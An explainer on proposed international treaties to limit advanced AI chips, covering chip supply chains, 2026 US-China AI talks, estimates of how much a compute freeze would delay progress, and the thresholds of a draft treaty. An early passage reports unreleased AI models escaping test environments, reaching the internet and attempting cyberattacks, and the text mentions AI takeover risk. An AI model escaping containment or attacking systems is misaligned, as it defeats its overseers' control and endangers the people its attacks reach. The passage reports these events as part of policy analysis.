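# Treaties limiting advanced AI chips: coverage, verification and military exemptions

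## What a chip treaty is and where diplomacy stands

A chip treaty would be an international agreement to limit and monitor the specialised processors that companies and governments use to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Its supporters want to slow the arrival of dangerous systems, above all superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such treaty exists, though researchers have published draft texts and engineers have studied how inspectors might check compliance. In 2026 the United States and China renewed the official talks on AI risk that they first held in 2024, but neither government has said that the new talks address limits on hardware.

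Many proponents most fear loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Others worry more about misuse, such as a terrorist getting a model's help with a biological weapon, or about one state gaining so large a military lead through AI that its rivals consider striking first. By autumn 2026, real incidents had added to the concern about loss of control. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), published on the law and security site Lawfare, describes unreleased models that broke out of their test environments inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Experts still disagree widely about the size of the danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction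 or something similarly bad at about 5%, while well over a third put it at 10% or more.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training or running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. A modern model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and nearly all its computation is multiplying and adding them. An AI chip does many thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

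Training creates or changes a model. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions are from the real text, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. For the largest models, the whole process uses tens of thousands of closely linked chips for months.

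Inference means running a finished model to answer users' questions, without changing its weights. One answer needs a handful of chips at most, so an operator can spread the work over many sites. Training and inference use largely the same hardware, so a company that bought chips to serve customers can use them for training instead. Reinforcement learning, a form of training, also consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before anyone can grade them. A treaty that restricts only training therefore still has to deal with chips whose owners say they are using them for something else.

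Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) of them per second at the precision common in training. The H100-equivalent uses that speed as a unit for comparing chips. Nvidia's later B200 counts as a little over two, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as roughly 0.8. The conversion is crude because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which can matter more than raw arithmetic for inference.

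Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP, which some models had exceeded by 2025. Assume the chips average 40% of their top speed, because chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The run then takes 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 H100s. At around $30,000 each, the chips alone cost nearly $900 million. With their servers and cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

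### Why hardware, and who makes it

Most of the case for regulating hardware follows from that arithmetic. Nobody can train a leading model on a few chips, and a building that holds 29,000 of them is hard to hide. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, says the computing power behind leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. It also notes that anyone with access can easily copy an algorithm or a dataset, whereas a chip is in one place at a time, so a government can count it or withhold it. Smugglers can still evade controls by diverting chips before they reach a secure site, according to the brief, and developers can do so by renting a data centre in a country with looser rules.

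The other attraction is that a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia's chips made up more than half of the AI computing capacity sold in 2025, and Google, Amazon and AMD designed most of the rest. Manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns onto silicon, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds every EUV machine in commercial use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that a single firm, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

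A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory, and SK Hynix alone had more than half the market in 2025. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a common base. TSMC also does most of the packaging, and in 2023 and 2024 a shortage of packaging capacity limited Nvidia's output more than any shortage of silicon did. If a treaty capped the number of new chips, inspectors could therefore count most of the world's supply at a few dozen factories in a handful of countries.

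China is the difficult case because it makes its own AI chips. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fabricates it with older lithography machines, which must print the finest patterns in several passes and so produce more defective chips. A third company, CXMT, is developing high-bandwidth memory. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 160,000 H100s. That was small compared with Nvidia's sales, which were in the millions, but it would have been enough for five simultaneous runs of the size calculated above.

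Chinese firms are trying to close the remaining gaps. In September 2025, Huawei announced plans to release new generations of its Ascend chips through 2028, with memory of its own design. In December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip. A limit that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would miss Chinese firms' output, and the amount missed would grow each year.

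### How a treaty differs from an export control

Under a chip treaty, each party would accept limits on its own AI chips in return for limits on the other's, and each would have to let the other check compliance. An export control, by contrast, is one state's law about what may leave its territory. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 to keep a rival behind. China did not consent to these rules and has no right under them to inspect anything, and they do not limit the size of the models American companies may train. Existing draft treaties differ on which chips and training runs they would limit.

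Export controls are unilateral, so governments can change them at will. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum on the May 2026 summit, describes Washington as still strict on the best chips and on advanced lithography while it eased the rules for Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100. Beijing had suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. By November, the United States had again tightened its limits on advanced AI chips, just before the two presidents met, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

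Export controls complicate a chip treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board remarks that chips are contested because they are easy to withhold, and some countries already use that power against others. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably suspect that a treaty's chip register would also be used to pick targets for the next round of controls. But controls may also help negotiations, because a state that has imposed them can offer to lift them.

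### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing had modest precedents to build on. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI risk. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months before that. At the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who saw a benefit for Washington in learning about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

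In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent said his concerns were runaway agents and non-state actors, especially in cyberspace, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong daily 信報. The two governments confirmed the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and open a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

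The agreement left most practical questions open. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which seems to rule out any international inspectorate for chips.

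On 2 October, a week after the summit, Donald Trump went further, rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety and announcing a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large US technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The talks continued, and on 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

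Chinese expectations for procedure were somewhat more ambitious. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November round settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Its proposals do not include chips either.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). This appears to go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but the claim rests on an American official's account. In the Chinese version, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026),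 Xi says more generally that the two countries should prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work. Even a detailed pledge would govern who approves a strike, not how many chips armed forces can buy or how large a model they can train.

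It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had presented that meeting as the occasion for advancing the dialogue. But neither government had publicly confirmed a separate session of officials by early December, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. The number of meetings is also unclear. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue within the trade talks had already taken place in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Yet when a reporter asked on 8 October when the new mechanism would first meet, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to another department. The safest reading is that the leaders' meeting replaced the exchange, or that officials met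 quietly or late.

Others have called for broader rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later, the British Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will pursue this agreement through its 2027 G20 presidency. Neither proposal sets a cap on chips, and neither does anything Washington and Beijing have agreed to.

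### What China would have to gain

If the two governments did turn to limits, the most obvious deal would have everyone stop where they are, which would preserve the American lead for as long as the deal lasted. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will never sign a pacing deal (an agreement to slow frontier development) that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling (holding back China's AI progress) and to give up that threat in exchange for a mutual deal. Chip export controls are the obvious way to throttle China's progress.

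A toy calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the threat might matter. Suppose first place in AI is worth 1 to China, and a secure second place, which the deal offers, is worth 0.4. Suppose also that an unrestricted race carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe worth −1, and that China has a 30% chance of finishing first if there is no catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) − 0.05, or about 0.50, so China refuses the deal. If throttling cuts its chance of winning to 5%, racing is worth only about 0.36 and the same deal becomes attractive. China could also come to accept a deal without any threat. If its leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, racing would be worth about 0.34 and they would accept. A better offer, such as equal ceilings that let China catch up, would raise the value of the deal above 0.4.

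The threat works only if Beijing believes Washington would lift the restrictions once China signed, and frequent changes in American chip policy make that harder to believe. It also weakens as Huawei and SMIC expand, so the United States has more to trade now than it will in a few years. China can answer pressure on chips with pressure on rare earths. American reluctance is another obstacle. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A ceiling that China could also reach would eventually end that lead.

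*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved in Shenzhen. The kind of bargain Salib and Goldstein propose would have to bring those disputes into the talks on AI risk. Bessent and He already handle both, which makes such a bargain easier to arrange than if separate ministries handled them.

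## Estimating how much a chip limit would slow AI

Whether any such agreement is worthwhile depends on how long a limit on chips would delay AI progress. Most estimates start from effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. When researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, a developer's effective compute doubles without any new chips. A hardware limit restricts physical computation, but effective compute can still grow as algorithms improve.

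### The basic calculation

Suppose physical compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a. Effective compute then grows by a factor of c × a each year, and a thousandfold gain takes ln 1000 ÷ (ln c + ln a) years. A freeze on physical compute sets c to 1, so the time becomes ln 1000 ÷ ln a. In 2024 analysts commonly put c at 4 and a at 3, which gives 2.8 years without a freeze and 6.3 years with one. The thousandfold gain is illustrative, because nobody knows how much effective compute separates today's models from superintelligence.

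Newer hardware figures are somewhat lower. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts growth in total computing capacity at 2.6x in a year, as of November 2026. Single companies can grow faster. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. But no company can outgrow the world's supply for long, and a treaty would cap everyone's chips, so 2.6x is the better rate for estimating its effect.

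Efficiency is harder to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that it improves about 3.5x a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, get about 3x by tracking what it costs to run models of a given quality and adjusting for falling hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure alongside an Epoch AI estimate that works out at 2.8x and a guess of 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement between these figures means less than it appears to, because some describe training and others inference.

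A far higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the training compute needed to match an existing capability level may fall by a factor of 60 each year. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because followers can train on a stronger model's outputs, so 60× is probably much too high for progress at the frontier. The estimate is more relevant to how soon a small cluster could reproduce a model that the treaty bans.

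| Efficiency growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain, chips growing 2.6x a year | Years with chips frozen | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.4 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 3.5x | 3.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 60x | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

At 3.5x, a freeze delays the thousandfold gain by 2.4 years. The 10x row is a rough stand-in for a world in which AI systems do much of the research. In that row, the gain takes 3 years with a freeze, about as long as it takes at 3.5x with no treaty. Without a freeze it would take 2.1 years, so the freeze still delays the gain, but by less than a year.

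A freeze would also add less delay if growth in compute slowed without a treaty. Epoch AI's 2025 *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that it soon would, because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see returns first. If growth fell from 2.6x to 1.6x a year, a freeze would add about 1.5 years instead of 2.4. Anthropic's spending shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

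### Inference and stockpiled chips

The formula counts computation regardless of how developers use it. A developer barred from larger training runs can instead let a finished model compute for longer on each question. Reasoning models do this by writing out long workings before they answer, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a 2025 finding that on some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. A limit on training alone would still allow this substitution, although it gets expensive because developers pay for training once but for the extra inference at every use.

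A freeze on all chips would narrow it if the treaty measured memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6x in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6x. Memory and the links between chips account for much of the difference. Under a cap that counted only FLOP per second, a state could therefore keep gaining inference capacity by replacing old chips with new ones of equal arithmetic speed.

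Chips stockpiled during a limit on training can speed up AI development when the limit ends. Suppose a treaty caps training for three years while factories keep producing, and the world's stock of chips still grows 2.6x a year. When the treaty lapses, developers have nearly 18 times as many chips as when it began, and better algorithms to run on them. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold: the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been. Ending the restriction gradually avoids the first condition. The second is a matter of degree, because training takes months and some research depends on earlier results.

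*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the AI 2027 scenario), calls such unused computing power "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff once an agreement ends. It proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side could disable chips that the other had added during the deal. A cap on chip production is simpler and leaves fewer chips to destroy, but it is also more disruptive because it takes chips away from hospitals and search engines as well as AI laboratories.

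### Experiments need chips too

A hardware limit would also slow algorithmic progress, which the calculation has so far treated as independent of hardware. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, usually at several sizes, and this takes a lot of chips.

Whitfill and colleagues model how algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on the compute spent on experiments, E. They assume that A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of capability, because algorithmic progress slows along with hardware growth.

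The same equation can describe a freeze. With E constant, efficiency after t years is (1 + βgt)^(1/β) times its starting value, where g is the initial growth rate. Progress continues but keeps slowing. At a starting pace of 3.5x a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 years if β is 0.25, meaning that the growth rate halves each time efficiency rises sixteenfold. It takes about 49 years if β is 0.5, meaning that the growth rate halves with each fourfold rise. The simple formula gave 5.5 years. These values of β are illustrative, but the estimate depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured well.

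Some evidence supports the compute side of the model. Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. The horizon at 50% success doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so that compute varied while the training algorithms stayed nearly the same. Time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation across models and benchmarks. The line flattened slightly at the top, and two families are a small sample.

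In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Using these projections in the model moves the forecast date for agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Since slower growth alone causes these delays, a freeze would cause much longer ones under this model.

The weak point is the assumption that experiments are the only bottleneck. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement makes them better at research. The paper's appendix adds a term for labour, with weight α, which can be extended to show what such a runaway would require. Suppose AI systems do all the labour, and the effective amount of labour rises in proportion to efficiency, A, because better algorithms let the same chips run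 more researchers. Under a freeze, the growth rate of efficiency then varies as A^(αλ−β), so progress speeds up if αλ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller, though more slowly than in the experiments-only model.

### How much of the research AI already does

The answer therefore depends partly on what AI contributes to AI research now. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated research. In one experiment at Anthropic, on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, used a simple model to forecast that AI would do more than 99% of AI research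 tasks by 2032.

Doing more of the tasks does not necessarily speed up the results, and IFP found mixed evidence on whether results have sped up. Anthropic's benchmarks showed faster improvement with its Mythos models than with their predecessors, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

Evidence from the autumn suggests that AI progress is accelerating. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a METR evaluation which found that the pace of capabilities progress at Anthropic had doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) cites a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which the prediction error of the company's models falls much faster over the past year or so than before. A smaller sign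 is that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI.

Taken at face value, a doubling would make a treaty that limits only hardware less effective. At the rates above, effective compute grows 2.6 × 3.5, or about 9x, a year. Doubling the pace means squaring that factor, to about 83x. If chips still contribute 2.6x, efficiency must be growing about 32x a year, and a chip freeze would delay a thousandfold gain in effective compute by only about five months. This is a crude inference from one company's internal index, and METR's public report omits most of the evidence it found most informative.

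It also ignores the chips that the speed-up depends on. O'Shei argues that engineers who write and debug code several times faster still have to wait for cluster time, power and clean data. The METR evaluation lends this some support. Anthropic staff informally reported that internal tools made them twelve times as productive, yet progress only doubled. If those reports are roughly right, something other than labour is holding research back, and experiments are the obvious candidate. Epoch AI argues in a July 2026 report that millions of virtual researchers would also be slowed by having to divide up their work and recombine it.

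The five-month figure looks too pessimistic and the 49-year figure far too optimistic. A hardware freeze would probably still delay each thousandfold gain by a year or more. The best argument for going further than a freeze is that the companies would keep their existing chips, which already support a fast research programme.

### Should a treaty restrict research as well?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes a treaty that would ban large training runs. Because any fixed limit on training becomes less effective as algorithms improve, the treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. States would enforce the research ban through national law and use interviews and whistleblowers to expose violations.

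The training run in the previous section needed 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If efficiency grows 3.5x a year, reaching the same capability over the same 100 days would take about 680 chips after three years and about 55 after five. Inspectors would be far less likely to find 55 hidden chips than 29,000. A treaty could lower its limits each year to compensate, but it would then cover increasingly small and ordinary computers.

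One objection is that a chip limit already restricts research, because experiments need chips. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives this some support, finding that more compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms over the previous decade. But a ban on large training runs leaves all small experiments legal, and a freeze leaves every existing chip available for them. Those experiments might produce a training method that needs far less compute, if one exists.

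Research bans also have drawbacks that chip limits don't. IFP warns that slower AI progress could mean slower growth and later cures for diseases, and that governments could misuse a new regulatory apparatus. Its proposal would take effect only once automated research crossed thresholds for severe risk, and would then steer chips and staff towards applications and safety work. This is attractive if governments can recognise the threshold in time, but they may not if capabilities jump as quickly as some of the autumn evidence suggests.

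*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great and companies can build it safely. A verified treaty that binds China would address the first reason but not the other two. The third is a dispute about technical safety, which no estimate of delay can settle.

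Dangerous research is hard to separate from useful research. Work on making models safer often makes them more capable, and AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture. The group would have companies publish the code and results of safety work. A company that used its safety computing power to improve capabilities would then bear the whole cost and share the gain with every competitor. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* backs openness across the field, so that people can find out which developments are frightening and stop those. Openness helps inspectors, but it also gives every new algorithm to anyone running a secret project, which the MIRI draft tries to prevent. A treaty would have to choose between publishing the most powerful methods and restricting them.

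Pachocki suggests a common limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Better algorithms would not weaken this limit the way they weaken a limit on FLOP, because it applies to the model's performance. Larsen and colleagues think it would help but less than other measures, partly because developers could game the metric.

The most practical compromise is to restrict researchers' computing power but not their ideas. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research and development compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate ceiling on single training runs as a backstop. These limits would cover AI systems that do research as well as human researchers, because those systems run on chips. They would do little to slow theoretical work that needs no compute. They also need reliable records of what each company's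 chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) stresses this need for nearly every restriction of this kind.

Unlike a freeze, a cap on research compute can also reduce it below the present level. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (rapid feedback in which AI improves AI) by about a year. They think this is probably too short a delay to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

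### Why published estimates range from days to a decade

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* reported. *AI 2040*, the group's scenario setting out the plan, puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 without the slowdown. Five months later the group estimated that an actual delay at an actual company would gain less than half a week.

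Anthropic put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. He also gives results for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one.

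| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays pretraining by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same milestones | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
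| US halt until China catches up | About 6 months to 1 year | Scher and colleagues; AI Futures Project |
| Verified US-China slowdown | 10 years, in a scenario | AI Futures Project |

Much of the gap comes from what each measure stops. During Anthropic's delay, its researchers can still run experiments and improve existing models, and its competitors carry on as before. The postponed run will also use better algorithms. At 3.5x a year, six weeks of progress makes training about 16% more efficient, which recovers part of the lost time. A 14-day waiting period is shorter but has a larger effect, because it applies to each new model and slows the feedback from one generation to the next. The 2040 plan goes furthest, restraining all the leading developers in both countries for years.

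The two numbers also have different origins. The two to three days come from a model that starts from current trends, while the ten years were chosen for a scenario presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. Two determined governments might decide to wait that long, but the scenario doesn't establish whether they would agree to a deal or whether it would hold. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes AI's dependence on a narrow chip supply chain as a source of real leverage, but its outlook for restraint in practice is still fairly pessimistic.

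By contrast, Amodei calls the same six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both judgements can be right. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay may set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. A treaty that bound every leading developer would largely remove that disadvantage, and each could then accept a much longer delay. Any large project left outside the limits, including a military one, would bring back part of the disadvantage.

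## Deciding which chips, training runs and states the treaty covers

Anything a treaty's definitions miss can keep growing while the treaty limits everything else, so drafters have to decide carefully what to limit, where to set the thresholds, which states to bind and how to respond to a breach. Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed draft so far, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators should revise.

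### Limiting training, chips or use

A treaty could limit chip production, possession of chips, the size of clusters, training runs or inference. Scher and colleagues put the main limit on training. Companies could keep running existing models in declared facilities, and factories could keep making chips under monitoring. The treaty's council could also choose to cap annual production.

Training is easier to limit than inference because it needs far more chips. Inspectors enforcing a limit on inference would have to find almost every small cluster in the world. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and no state could prove to a rival that it had destroyed every copy.

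A limit on training therefore has to start before anyone trains a model that is too dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence through inference alone. That judgement looks weaker now that METR has found that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled in a year. A treaty signed in 2027 might also have to restrict what existing models do, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

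Leaving the chips in place also shortens breakout time, the time between deciding to break the treaty and having the prohibited system. The cluster of 29,000 H100s described earlier would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in one day. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips and chip factories could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips because the chips have benefits and they expect monitoring to work.

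*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a good argument for making the production cap compulsory. It models two rivals who pause frontier development while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. After two years of pause, the extra chips cut that catch-up time to 5.7 months.

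The less time a state has to respond to a secret breach, the more closely it must monitor its rival. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 32. These illustrative figures depend on assumed national payoffs, but a cap on chip production would slow the fall in catch-up time under almost any assumptions.

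### Where the draft draws its lines

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Older models need a separate rule because no treaty can recall copies of weights that are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The draft caps post-training, which here means any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, at 10^23 FLOP.

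These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the 10^26 run used as an example earlier is a hundred times the limit. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties from 10^25 FLOP but does not ban anything at that level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposals for international agreements set thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds vary ten-thousandfold partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

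A treaty also has to define what counts as an operation, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers (FP8) as with 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve its official total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

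The limit on clusters supports the limit on training. States must declare any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own one.

Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit speed perform 16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10^15, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations per second. An undeclared cluster of this size could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The weak point is post-training, since the same cluster reaches the 10^23 cap in 73 days. A secret project could practically run for that long, and it could start from a powerful model that someone else had already paid to train.

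Better algorithms make all these limits less safe over time. If efficiency triples each year, the cluster limit must fall from 16 chips to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three to hold capability constant. Inspectors would then be looking for single chips. At 60x a year, the highest estimate mentioned earlier, the limit would fall below one chip within the first year. The draft's research ban is meant to prevent these efficiency gains.

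The training limit probably already allows more capable models than it did when it was chosen. If training efficiency triples each year, 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 achieves roughly what 4 × 10^24 FLOP did then. That larger figure is about the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025.

### Hard cases

Gaming cards use much the same technology as data-centre chips. The draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, but leaves the details to an annex. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer cards and treats their potential for violations as an open question.

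The draft's formula counts Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card as about a third of an H100, so 48 of them exceed the threshold. A large internet café may own that many. The draft counts chips that merely share a location, so the café might have to register, although slow connections make its machines nearly useless for training a large model. It would be better to count gaming cards only when fast links join them. Data-centre chips should count even when unconnected, because a hidden stockpile could become a cluster in days.

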